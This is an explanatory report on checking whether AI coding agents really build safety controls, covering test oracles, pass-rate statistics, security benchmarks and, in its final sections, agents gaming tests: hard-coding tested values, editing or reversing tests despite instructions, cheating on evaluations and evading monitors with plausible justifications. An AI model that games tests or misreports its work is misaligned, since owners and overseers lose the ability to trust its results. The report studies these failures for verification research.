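# Verifying That AI Coding Agents Really Implemented the Safety Controls They Were Given

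## What counts as evidence that code enforces a safety control?

A coding agent is a language model that works on programming tasks by editing files and running commands and tests. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) describe the agent's work as a loop in which the model proposes an action and the surrounding software executes it and returns the result, until the agent submits its work or the run ends. The operator in their case study had no training in software engineering and used agents to build a healthcare platform, with payroll, access control and backups, that she could not have written herself.

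Programs like hers need safety controls, which are parts that must prevent or limit a harmful outcome, such as a permission check, a spending limit, a human approval step or a log. Whoever receives the code has to decide whether it contains the controls and whether they work. Agents write more code than developers can review, so oversight comes to rest on the automated test suite, as Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues observe in *SpecBench* (2026). What a passing suite proves about a control depends on which cases the tests try and how often they would pass if the control were missing.

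### Specifications, tests and oracles

A specification states what a program must and must not do, in ordinary or formal language. A test is code that runs the program on a chosen input and checks whether it behaved as expected. A test suite is a collection of tests. An acceptance criterion is a condition that delivered code must meet to be accepted. It is usually an executable check, and often requires that the whole test suite pass. Programmers also measure line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run at least once during the tests, though a line can run without any test checking what it did.

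Every test needs a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether the observed behaviour was right. The simplest oracle is an expected value that the tester typed in. For example, if a test sends €50 to Anna, her balance should rise by €50. For many programs there is no easy and reliable way to produce the expected value, which is known as the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, compares real oracles with an imaginary one that is always right, called the ground truth. An oracle is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. In general, an oracle cannot be both. Where neither a formal specification nor an older version of the program settles the matter, a person who knows what the program is for has to decide.

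### The transfer gate

The transfer gate is a function in an imaginary payment program. Amounts are in whole euros, and indented lines run only if the condition above them is true.

```
function transfer(payee, amount, token):
    if amount >= 10000:
        answer = approvals.redeem(token, payee)
        # answer is "valid", "invalid" or "no answer"
        if answer != "valid":
            log_refusal(payee, amount, answer)
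            return REFUSED
    bank.send(payee, amount)
    return SENT
```

Its specification has five requirements:

- R1: A transfer of €10,000 or more needs a valid human approval token.
- R2: A token works once and only for the payee it names.
- R3: If the approval service does not answer, the program refuses the transfer.
- R4: The program logs every refusal.
- R5: No other route in the program moves money.

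The line with `redeem` contacts the approval service. In a single step, the service checks that a human issued the token for this payee and that nobody has used it, then marks it as used. If it marked the token later, two requests arriving together could both get through on one token. The program refuses the action if the service returns anything other than "valid" or doesn't respond. Engineers say a program fails closed when it refuses an action because the control itself cannot run.

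Nobody can confirm R2 or R5 from these lines alone. R2 depends on what the approval service does inside `redeem`, and R5 requires that `bank.send` appear nowhere else in the program.

### Why a control is harder to test than a feature

Suppose an agent delivers a version of the gate that contains only the last two lines. Anna still receives her €50, a €12,000 transfer with a valid token still goes through, and every test modelled on ordinary use passes. This version behaves differently from the correct one only when somebody tries to send €12,000 without a token.

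*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls preventing all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement", because showing that a system meets it requires showing that its designers anticipated every threat. Errors that open an unwanted path "will not be noticed during normal use", because normal use seldom includes attempts to take that path. A mistake in a rule that grants permission tends to keep out people who should get in, and they complain, whereas a mistake in a rule that excludes people tends to let them in, and nobody complains. Two of the paper's design principles are therefore to refuse access by default, of which R3 is an instance, and to check every access to every object, which is the idea behind R5.

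Apple shipped an example in September 2012. Its code for secure web connections ran a series of steps and used the instruction `goto fail` to jump to the end of the function if a step produced an error. One `goto fail` was accidentally followed by a second, which ran unconditionally, so the program skipped the rest of the signature check and reported success. As Bland recounts in *Finding More Than One Worm in the Apple*, this left hundreds of millions of devices vulnerable for 17 months to attackers who could get between a user and a website and impersonate the site. Ordinary connections still worked because genuine sites have valid signatures.

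People disagreed afterwards about whether a test should have caught it. Adam Langley, who worked on the Chromium browser, wrote on the blog ImperialViolet (2014) that a test could have caught it, but only with difficulty, since someone would have to build a separate implementation of the protocol just to send invalid handshakes. Bland disagrees that it would have been difficult. He moved the faulty algorithm into its own function, made its final step fail on purpose, and within a couple of hours had a test that expected a failure and received a success. His working code is strong evidence that the test took little effort, although he rearranged Apple's program first and already knew which fault he was looking for. The two men largely agree that the test must include a case the program ought to reject.

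The transfer gate has only a few such cases, but they are awkward to test. For R1, the tester sends €12,000 with no token, and again with a forged one. For R2, the tester uses one token twice, and attaches Anna's token to a payment to Boris. For R3, the tester replaces the approval service with a stand-in that never responds. For R4, the tester reads the log after each refusal. No call to `transfer` can test R5, because a violation would be elsewhere in the program, such as in a refund routine that calls `bank.send` directly, so someone has to search the whole program for it.

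Even a tester who tries forbidden actions can try only a few of them. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, gives the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The tester can only sample, and a sample may leave out whole classes of critical inputs. Dijkstra concluded that tests can reveal that a program has bugs, but can never establish that it has none. If an agent wrote `>` where the gate needs `>=`, only an amount of exactly €10,000 would reveal the fault. A test of a thousand random amounts between one euro and a million would miss it about 99.9% of the time.

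Dijkstra's argument applies only if the tester treats the program as a closed box. The lecture *On the reliability of programs* recommends reading the code and arguing from its structure that if certain cases work, all the others must. Anyone who reads the gate sees a single comparison with 10,000, and can argue that 9,999 and 10,000 stand in for every other amount. Combined with that reading, the two tests provide considerable evidence, but only about the code that someone has read.

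### From intention to production

Several steps separate what the owner of the payment program wants from what happens to the money:

intention → written requirement → check → verdict → code in production

R1 to R5 already omit part of what the owner intended. Presumably the owner wants a human to look at every large outflow, but the requirements allow a caller to send €30,000 as four transfers of €7,500. They also don't tie a token to an amount, so an approval meant for €12,000 would also release €900,000. Code that meets all five requirements will pass a test derived from them but can still do what the owner feared.

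The check may then measure something other than what the requirement specifies. On the platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied, several monitors confirmed that intermediate steps of a backup had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. The equivalent for R3 would be a test that checks for the word REFUSED in the function's output but never checks the bank account. Coding agents may also modify their own tests, as Ferris and Bonilla point out, so the check that ran may differ from the one originally written.

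Even when individual checks are sound, the overall result can be misleading. An audit on the same platform stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If the gate's suite has twenty tests, the one for R3 crashes before it reports, and the rest pass, a report of that kind shows 100%. The study covers one operator and one platform, reconstructed from two interviews and six months of project records, so it shows that these problems occur, but not how often.

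Finally, a verdict may be correct for the code that was checked but not for the code that is running. Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a technician failed to copy new order-routing code to one of eight servers. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), nobody reviewed the installation. The eighth server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched it on. Power Peg originally had a safety control, a counter that stopped it once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and did not retest the function. When the flag switched Power Peg on again, 212 customer orders became some 4 million executions in about 45 minutes. The other seven servers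 processed their orders correctly, so a favourable verdict on the new code would have been correct but would not have prevented the loss. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails with the words "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

### How far a pass should raise confidence

A check's miss rate is the share of broken implementations it accepts, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct implementations it rejects. A faithful check accepts everything the specification permits and rejects everything it forbids. The two rates correspond roughly to failures of soundness and completeness as Barr and colleagues define them. The match is rough because they judge an oracle only on the behaviour it is given, whereas a test suite with a perfect oracle still accepts broken code if none of its tests triggers the failure.

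Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what each rate does. Let p be the probability, before any test, that the control works, f the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate. Then

P(control works, given a pass) = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)m]

In this illustrative example, 700 of 1,000 implementations of the gate enforce the control and 300 do not, so p is 70%. Two test suites each pass 95% of the correct implementations, but one also passes 60% of the broken ones, while the other passes only 5% of them.

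| | Miss rate 60% | Miss rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct implementations that pass | 665 | 665 |
| Broken implementations that pass | 180 | 15 |
| Share of passing implementations that are correct | 79% | 98% |

Both suites pass, but a pass on the first raises confidence that the gate works from 70% to only about 79%, compared with about 98% for the second. At 79%, roughly one in five accepted gates does not work.

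The false-alarm rate has much less influence on what a pass means. If it rises from 5% to 40% in the better suite, a pass still implies about a 97% chance that the implementation is correct. A failure becomes less informative, however, because about half of the rejected implementations are now correct, and people who notice this may start to approve implementations that fail. Acting on false alarms can also do harm. The most consequential incident in Ferris and Bonilla's study came from a monitor that classified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly attempted an automated repair, which disrupted operations.

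Passing a test raises confidence in code only if correct code passes more often than broken code. *CVeDRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write tests as code verifiers, derives a threshold from this condition for automatically generated tests, whose expected values may be wrong. Correct code must pass a single test with a probability above 1/(1 + c), where c is the average branch coverage, the share of the alternatives at the program's decision points that the tests run through. At 50% coverage, the threshold is two thirds. It is only as reliable as coverage is as an estimate of the chance that a test exposes a fault.

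A prior of 70% is close to agents' success rate on ordinary requests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 requests drawn from real open-source projects, with each request starting from the code left by the previous one. The agents completed between 66% and 84% of the individual requests, judged by tests they never saw. They relied on their own tests when submitting their work, but those tests barely lowered the chance of an unnoticed mistake, so the tests look more like the first suite than the second. The requests were for changes in behaviour generally, so the prior for safety controls could well be different.

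The share of accepted programs that are broken is a different quantity from the miss rate. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, had coding agents write new tests for 106 problems from AtCoder, a programming-contest site, and ran them on 20,375 programs that the official tests had accepted. One agent's tests exposed 589 of these, or 2.9%, as faulty on legal inputs. The combined tests of five agents exposed 906, or 4.4%. These percentages are the same kind of figure as the 21% and 2% of accepted gates that are broken in the example above, and they are minimums, since further tests might expose more. Calculating a miss rate would also require the number of broken programs that contestants submitted.

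A suite's miss rate depends on where the broken code comes from, and it is likely to be higher for code whose author could see the tests and wrote to fit them. It also differs from one control to the next. A suite of two hundred tests might catch 95% of all broken versions of the payment program but contain no test in which the approval service fails to respond. A version that violates only R3 would then pass exactly as often as a correct one, so a pass is no evidence that the program enforces R3.

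## How often does agent-written code work but leave a control missing or incomplete?

The 70% prior in the last example came from ordinary programming requests. To find the equivalent for controls, researchers run two sets of tests on the same program without showing the agent either set. Functional tests check that the program does what the user asked. Security tests attack the program and pass if the attack fails. If a program passes the functional tests but fails the security tests, it works, but a control is missing or does not stop the attack.

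The attacks exploit general kinds of vulnerability, such as a missing permission check or a file path that leads out of the permitted folder. They don't target approval steps like the transfer gate's, so the results apply to the gate only by analogy. The results also depend heavily on whether anyone told the agent that the program needed the control.

### When the request leaves security out

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the SusVibes benchmark from human programmers' mistakes. They searched open-source Python projects for changes that fixed a vulnerability and added tests for it. For each change, they took the version before the fix and removed the vulnerable feature. A language model then wrote a request for the feature based on that earlier version, so the request did not include the fix. The agent had to write the feature from scratch inside the project.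 The tests added with the original fix became the security tests, after a person checked that they did not require one particular solution.

The published benchmark has 186 tasks. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, had the highest functional pass rate of the twelve combinations of agent software and model, at 57% of tasks. It passed both the functional and security tests on 11.8% of tasks, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable.

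Newer models write working code far more often. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (LSCBench; Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned each of 150 vulnerabilities in seven programming languages into three tasks, in which the agent fills in a function, writes whole files or rebuilds a large part of the project. The 450 requests describe what the software should do but don't mention security. To check their security tests, the researchers ran them on vulnerable code with the text of the fix pasted in as comments, and dropped any task where that code passed. Six agents with 2026 models passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but passed both the functional and the security tests on only 16.4% to 25.1%. On 252 of the 450 tasks, no agent produced secure code. The best agent secured all three versions of a task for only 12% of the vulnerabilities, so a model that handles a weakness once may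 well miss it the next time.

Claude Fable 5, the best agent, wrote 450 programs, and 336 of them failed the security tests. The functional tests had a miss rate of 88%, because 297 of those 336 programs passed them. Of the 114 programs that passed the security tests, 113 also passed the functional tests. Passing the functional tests therefore raises the probability that a program is secure only from 25.3% to 27.6%.

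These rates apply to tasks where a control is easy to forget, not to agent-written code in general. Both benchmarks consist of features that somebody had already implemented insecurely, and Wu and colleagues favoured large fixes in large projects.

How often the agents wrote code that was both working and secure depended on the type of security problem. Pooled over the six agents, the rate was highest for memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, at 34% of attempts. It was 18% for access control, 2.4% for server-side request forgery (in which an attacker gets a server to fetch something it should not), and 0.7% for exposure of private information. Wu and colleagues attribute this pattern to where the necessary knowledge comes from. Checking for an empty list is part of writing a loop well, but which data a program may reveal is a policy that the code doesn't contain.

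In one of their cases, six agents rebuilt a service that runs a system command using stored text. Four of them, without being asked, passed the text as a list of separate arguments, which prevents an attacker from adding a second command. Another case involved a function in LocalAI, a program for running AI models, that fetches a file from an address supplied by the user. All six agents wrote code that would read any file on the server's disk. The original fix had added one check, that the file must be inside the models folder.

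The transfer gate's requirements are mostly of the second kind. A careful programmer might think of R3, which requires refusing a transfer when the approval service does not respond, but nobody could work out from a payment function that the threshold is €10,000.

The most recent scores come from Endor Labs, which sells a security product for coding agents and so has an interest in showing that agent-written code is unsafe. It runs commercial agents on an extended version of SusVibes. At the end of May 2026, the top entry on its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* produced code that was both working and secure for 24.0% of tasks. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports that by 8 September, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code had produced working code for 87.2% of tasks and code that was also secure for 37.4%. GPT-6 Astra in Codex had reached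 82.1% and 34.1%. Scores also depend on the agent software. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that the earlier Fable 5 produced working and secure code for 19.6% of tasks in Claude Code but 29% in Cursor.

Endor Labs tells its agents to follow security best practices, so its figures are not directly comparable with those from SusVibes. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, explains that the company also adjusts its scores by removing solutions in which the agent recovered the known fix from memory, the web or the project's history, and by leaving out tasks whose security tests require details that hardly anyone could guess. Compagna reports a score of 36.9% for Fable 5.1, which differs from Haynes's figure by one task.

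Haynes calculates that 67 of Fable 5.1's 156 working patches, or 43%, were secure. Haynes calls this a step change from roughly 30% for the previous Fable and GPT models, but Claude Opus 5 had already reached 44% in the same table. Fable 5.1 beats Opus 5 by producing more working patches, which are no more likely to be secure. Because finding the 67 secure patches requires reviewing all 156, Haynes estimates that review would cost about $7,800, compared with $672 for running the agent.

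### Programs written from a description alone

The agents in those studies worked inside existing projects, which may have steered them towards the old vulnerable design. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests code written without an existing project. Its benchmark has 307 short plain-language descriptions, each with functional and security tests derived from it. Each security test specifies an attack and an effect that the attack must not have, so the program may reject the malicious input, clean it up or handle it safely in some other way.

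One of their examples shows why such tests cannot just compare outputs. Two programs read a file at a path the user supplies, and both return the right result for an ordinary path. The tester then supplies a path such as `../../etc/passwd`, which leads outside the permitted area because each `..` moves up one folder. The vulnerable program tries to open the forbidden file, fails and returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing". The secure program rejects the path before touching any file and also returns `None`. Both finish with the same exit code, so a test that compares outputs passes both.

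Only an execution trace, a record of what each program did while running, distinguishes the programs. The vulnerable program attempted exactly what the control should prevent, and an attacker who finds a forbidden file that the program can read will presumably get its contents.

Patir and colleagues therefore used a language model to judge whether the attack succeeded, based on the code, the output, the trace and the forbidden effect. Its verdicts matched human labels fairly well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 0.9. Agreement was lower for code and database injection, which had only five or six labelled cases each.

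Ten models wrote programs without an agent's tools. The best, GPT-5, passed every test of both kinds on 14.8% of tasks in Python and about 8% in each of C++ and JavaScript. The Codex agent with GPT-5.4 reached 24.3% in Python. OpenHands, a different agent with the same model, reached 9.5%, partly because over half its actions were chores such as listing folders in an empty workspace.

Missing controls only partly explain these low figures. GPT-5 passed all the functional tests on only 38.6% of Python tasks. When the researchers examined 15 functional failures, 14 involved the form of the output, such as an unexpected wrapper around the result, and the description had not specified that form. Of the GPT-5 programs that passed the functional tests, about 38% were also secure, close to Fable 5.1's 43% on the Endor Labs tasks. GPT-5 passed 73% of the individual security tests but passed the complete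 set for only 35% of tasks, so many of its programs stopped some attacks and let others through.

### Unable to write the control, or never told to?

An agent that omits a control may be unable to write it, or may not have realised that anyone wanted it. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, calls these a capability failure and a specification failure. Writing the requirement down can fix only a specification failure. Farinha argues that benchmarks such as DualGauge confuse the two by testing for requirements that they do not give to the model. This is true of most of DualGauge's design, though some task descriptions include part of what the tests check. One, for a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers, includes an instruction to guard against infinite loops.

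Farinha tested the idea by giving Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, security requirements before it wrote each program. A server chose the requirements from a security manual based on the task's text, without access to the tests. On 59 Python tasks from DualGauge, the share that passed all security tests rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. The number of tests passed for log injection, in which an attacker plants false entries in a log, rose from zero to all nine, so the model could evidently already write that control before it was given the requirements.

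The number of tasks that passed both kinds of test, which Farinha had chosen in advance as the main measure, rose only from 12 to 18. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine if the requirements had no effect. The number that passed all functional tests fell from 25 to 20. Farinha traced some of the failures to stricter code. In seven of the tasks that became secure, the program enforced a requirement that a functional test did not allow for.

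The same thing happened on BaxBench, a benchmark in which the model writes the server side of a web application and the testers run real attacks on it. One program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used `pass1`. Another would not start because the benchmark supplied a secret key only 11 characters long. These failures look like false alarms unless the owner needs the program to accept such short values. For example, a program that locks out existing customers with five-character passwords is broken.

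Farinha wrote the manual and designed the server, and so has a stake in the result. Both are public, and Farinha fixed their contents before using the benchmarks, but no outside expert had reviewed the requirements. The samples are small, with 59 DualGauge tasks and 28 BaxBench scenarios, each attempted once. The DualGauge judge also marked every security test as passed for two programs that had not run properly. The DualGauge experiment had no group that received only a general reminder about security, so some of the improvement may come from mentioning security at all.

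LSCBench suggests this effect can be large. Wu and colleagues reran four of their agents with one extra sentence asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". Three improved by 15 to 21 percentage points, with little change in how well their code worked, while the fourth barely changed. The table compares the share of tasks that passed both kinds of test before and after each addition.

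| Text added to the request | Model and benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general sentence | GPT-5.6-Sol, LSCBench | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| One general sentence | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, LSCBench | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Requirements from the manual | Claude Opus 4.7, DualGauge | 20.3% | 30.5% |
| Requirements from the manual | Claude Opus 4.5, BaxBench | 61% | 64% |
| List of the weaknesses under test | Claude Opus 4.5, BaxBench | 61% | 82% |

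The rows come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Older models may also respond differently. On SusVibes, naming the relevant type of weakness raised security by only about 3 points and lowered functionality by as much as 7, according to Zhao's conference slides. Even on LSCBench, the reminder hardly helped with information exposure or request forgery. A general instruction to be secure doesn't specify which data the agent should withhold, so someone has to write that policy down.

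In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write four kinds of network program using the same agent software, then attacked the programs. When the models were given a written security specification, the median model's programs let through at most 4% of attacks for three of the four kinds, but 15% for DNS resolvers, which look up the numerical address behind a website's name.

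Much of the trouble came from the absence of a defence called 0x20. With 0x20, the resolver randomly mixes capital and small letters in the name it asks about, and drops any reply that does not repeat the same mixture. A forger who cannot see the question has to guess the mixture. The specification omitted this rule. When the researchers asked the models beforehand which checks a resolver needs, 13 of the 14 that later wrote one mentioned 0x20, by a generous keyword count, but none of the 42 resolvers written by the 14 models contained it. After the researchers added the rule to the specification, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 34%.

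In Farinha's terms, most of this was a specification failure. The models had learned about the defence and many could write it, but they built what the specification listed. The remaining 34% has another cause, because by then the specification included the rule. Adding the rule improved only that check, whereas deleting a rule weakened the programs on other checks too. The result may not apply to ordinary business software, because network protocols have unusually thorough public standards that the models have probably seen in training.

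Li and colleagues also looked for easier ways to predict which checks a program would have. In 22 of the 26 cases where a program lacked a particular check, the model had named that check when asked. They got better predictions by having the model play the resolver in a conversation and attacking it there, but in 10 of the 26 cases the model applied the check in conversation and left it out of the program.

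Agents also struggle when security is the whole task. In *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted vulnerabilities in working projects and had agents find and repair them without being told their locations. The best of nine models succeeded on 28.33% of 353 tasks. A repair has to block the hidden attacks and keep the program working, so an agent that strengthens one layer but leaves another way in gets no credit. The figure partly reflects the design, because the researchers generate new tasks at whatever difficulty best separates the models. Repairing someone else's code also differs from writing a control into new code.

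### The forms a missing control takes

A control can be missing even when the code contains something that looks like it. Patir and colleagues examined ten failures to control input and found that nine of the programs had a guard, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden words, that did not cover the attack. In another case, a program tried to confine users to one folder by joining the folder's name to the path they typed. Python's joining function discards the folder if the typed path starts from the root of the disk, and the trace showed the program listing the contents of `/usr/bin`. A transfer gate with the same kind of fault might check that a token has the right length without confirming with the approval service that it is valid.

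Some controls exist in the code but never run. Security experts working with Wu and colleagues read 20 failed attempts by each model and found that GLM-5.3 tended to ship checks that it declared but never called. A gate could likewise contain a complete `requires_approval` function that nothing calls, or read a transfer limit from its settings and then ignore it. A reviewer who searches for the control by name will find it even though it has no effect.

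Tests of general robustness are unlikely to expose a missing control. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to rebuild ten Linux utilities from their manuals. Agents turned each manual into a checklist of features, wrote tests for the items and implemented them one at a time. The researchers then fuzz tested the programs, feeding them random input and looking for crashes and hangs. The new versions were typically at least as reliable as the human-written ones, with fewer memory errors but more hangs. This is good evidence that agents can write robust code from a detailed specification. But a program can accept an option and then ignore it without crashing or hanging, so fuzz testing would not reveal the omission.

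A control may also run at the wrong moment. Haynes describes a fault in the compiler for the Vyper programming language. The compiler recorded the length of a list before it had finished copying the contents, and later safety checks that relied on that length passed when they should have failed. Swapping two steps fixed the fault, and swapping them back breaks none of the project's functional tests. Waiting too long to mark a transfer token as used would be the same kind of fault.

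Agents sometimes leave out a control because they copy code that lacked it. Experts who read the failed LSCBench attempts found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. This may explain why, oddly, GPT-5.6-Sol did worse in the same study when it filled in single functions (working and secure code for 20.0% of tasks) than when it rebuilt large parts of a project (30.7%). Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing the code around a missing function leads the agent to restore the original code.

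In other cases the danger comes from a library's default behaviour. Kimi-K3 was asked to write a feature that imports settings from an uploaded file, and it used the standard reader for that file format. By default, that reader can create arbitrary objects on the server from the file's contents, which an attacker can use to run code. Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a problem it found with corrupted files, but none of the checks used a malicious file, and all four hidden attacks succeeded. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe reader and passed the same functional tests.

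Finally, an agent can omit a refusal rule listed in the specification and still pass every test it can see. Li and colleagues gave their agents five to eight public tests for each kind of program, and up to three rounds of repair if any failed. All of these tests covered normal operation, and none sent a reply that the resolver should drop. A resolver that accepts a reply with the wrong mixture of letters can therefore pass them all, whether or not the agent was trying to fit its code to the tests.

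## Do coding agents write code to fit the tests they can see?

An agent can pass even tests that cover a control by writing code that returns the expected answer for the tested inputs and ignores the requirement for all others. This is test gaming, making tests pass without meeting the specification. Many papers call it reward hacking, a term from AI training for earning a high score without doing the intended task. One way to detect it is to compare the code's results on visible tests, which the agent can see while it works, with its results on held-out tests, which the testers keep from the agent and run afterwards.

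### From a special case to an edited test

Suppose the agent building the transfer gate can see three tests. A €50 transfer to Anna should return SENT, a €12,000 transfer with a valid token should return SENT, and a €12,000 transfer with no token should return REFUSED. This version passes all three:

```
function transfer(payee, amount, token):
    if amount == 12000 and token == none:
        return REFUSED
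    bank.send(payee, amount)
    return SENT
```

The function never contacts the approval service. It will send €12,001 without a token and €12,000 with a forged one. The three tests have 100% line coverage.

Agents have found more elaborate methods than this. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, working on a database tool, wrote code that checked for the exact settings one test used, counted the calls, and returned a different database name on the second call. A gate could pass a test of R2 in the same way. The test uses one token twice and expects SENT and then REFUSED, so a program that refuses every second call will pass.

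In one case, a test required an error code to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 wrote an object that counts as equal to any string. If the gate returned such an object, every test of its answer would pass, whether the test required SENT or REFUSED.

The bluntest way to pass a test is to edit it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was told in capital letters not to modify the tests, but it reversed one test's assertion and added a comment to justify the change. To do the same with the gate, an agent would only have to replace REFUSED with SENT in the third test.

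Other programs are harder to classify. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes "heuristic" solutions to contest problems, such as a program that computes the answer for small inputs and returns 0 for all large ones because 0 is usually right. A comparable gate would refuse large transfers without a token but accept any text as a token. The agent that wrote it may have been gaming the tests or may have made a poor attempt at the real rule, and the code would look the same either way.

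### When a test contradicts the specification

Zhong and colleagues avoided this classification problem by creating tests that no correct program can pass. They took tasks from two benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair real open-source projects, and LiveCodeBench, which collects programming-contest problems. A language model then changed the tests by altering one expected value or adding a test that contradicted an existing one. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran the changed tests on both the unrepaired project and the original developers' repair, and discarded any that either version passed. An agent could pass the remaining tests only by violating the specification or by tampering.

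For the transfer gate, the equivalent is a test that expects the result SENT for a €12,000 transfer with no token. A real project could well contain such a test if somebody wrote it before the owner introduced R1.

The agents could read and edit the tests, and they could submit up to ten times, seeing which tests had failed after each attempt. They were told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Even so, GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76% of the 349 SWE-bench tasks when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On the 103 contest problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%.

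Agents gamed the tests more often on tasks whose original versions were easier, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the gaming. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand a project before it can find a shortcut. More capable models generally gamed more, but the newer Claude models gamed less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Gabor and colleagues object that many of these violations consist of correcting a wrong test, which breaks the instructions but is arguably what a project's owner would want. The objection is strongest for the Claude models, which mainly edited tests. When a single expected value in a test was wrong, the OpenAI models mostly damaged the product by writing special cases into the program. If an outdated test expects SENT for an unapproved €12,000 transfer, correcting the test preserves R1, but adding a special case sends the money without approval. Still,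 an agent that edits tests it judges to be wrong may also change a correct one.

These percentages apply only to tasks that the agent could not pass honestly. On 145 contest problems with sound tests, Gabor and colleagues found that GPT-5 hard-coded answers to test cases once. On nine others, whose tests contained errors or rejected some valid answers, it did so four times. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but like *ImpossibleBench*, this result suggests that agents are much more likely to game a test they cannot pass honestly.

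### Instructions, access to the tests and a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues also varied the conditions under which the agents worked. The table shows the share of impossible tasks with contradictory tests that agents passed, so lower is better.

| Change | Model and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, contest problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | o3, contest problems | over 85% | 33% |
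| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask a human | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask a human | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instructions asked for a function that followed the specification and passed all the tests. Dropping the request to pass the tests made little difference, since GPT-5 and o3 still gamed over 85% of the contest problems. Telling the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test did help, but it had only a small effect in the larger SWE-bench projects.

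The option to stop worked much better there for the OpenAI models, but its effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. An agent that found an error in the task could submit `flag_for_human_intervention`, which ended the run at once. The option slightly reduced success on ordinary tasks, presumably because agents sometimes gave up on work they could have finished.

Hiding the tests brought gaming close to zero, but it also made agents worse at the original tasks because they could no longer check their work. Making the tests read-only restored their performance. This worked especially well with Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly gamed the tests by editing them, but it doesn't stop an agent from special-casing a tested value with code like `amount == 12000`. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the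 rate on impossible tasks, which agents can pass only by gaming the tests, from 33% to 38%.

More recent models still don't reliably obey an instruction not to cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026) reports on 22 models attempting 23 cybersecurity tasks. Cheating included looking up published solutions and reading the answer from the evaluation's own files. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when models were given a list of forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Under the strictest wording, eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Some of the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the evaluation's infrastructure.

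*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports that gaming can also spread through shared code when agents build on each other's work, although code review reduces it.

The remaining option is to let the agent work and look for gaming afterwards. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models as monitors to review records of successful runs on impossible tasks. The monitors caught 86–89% of the gaming on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one missed case, the task was to replace an outdated setting, but the altered test required the outdated value to take priority. The agent gave it priority and described this as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

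It is also hard for monitors to locate the cheating within a long run. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a benchmark of 169 runs by research agents, averaging 264 commands each. In the median run, the cheating took a single command. Claude Opus 5, the best of the models at identifying the right commands, reached an F1 score of only 0.65. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* therefore treats the cheating rates from the institute's own monitor as minimums. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a monitor by planting exploits that leave a detectable trace if an agent uses them.

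### Rates in late 2026

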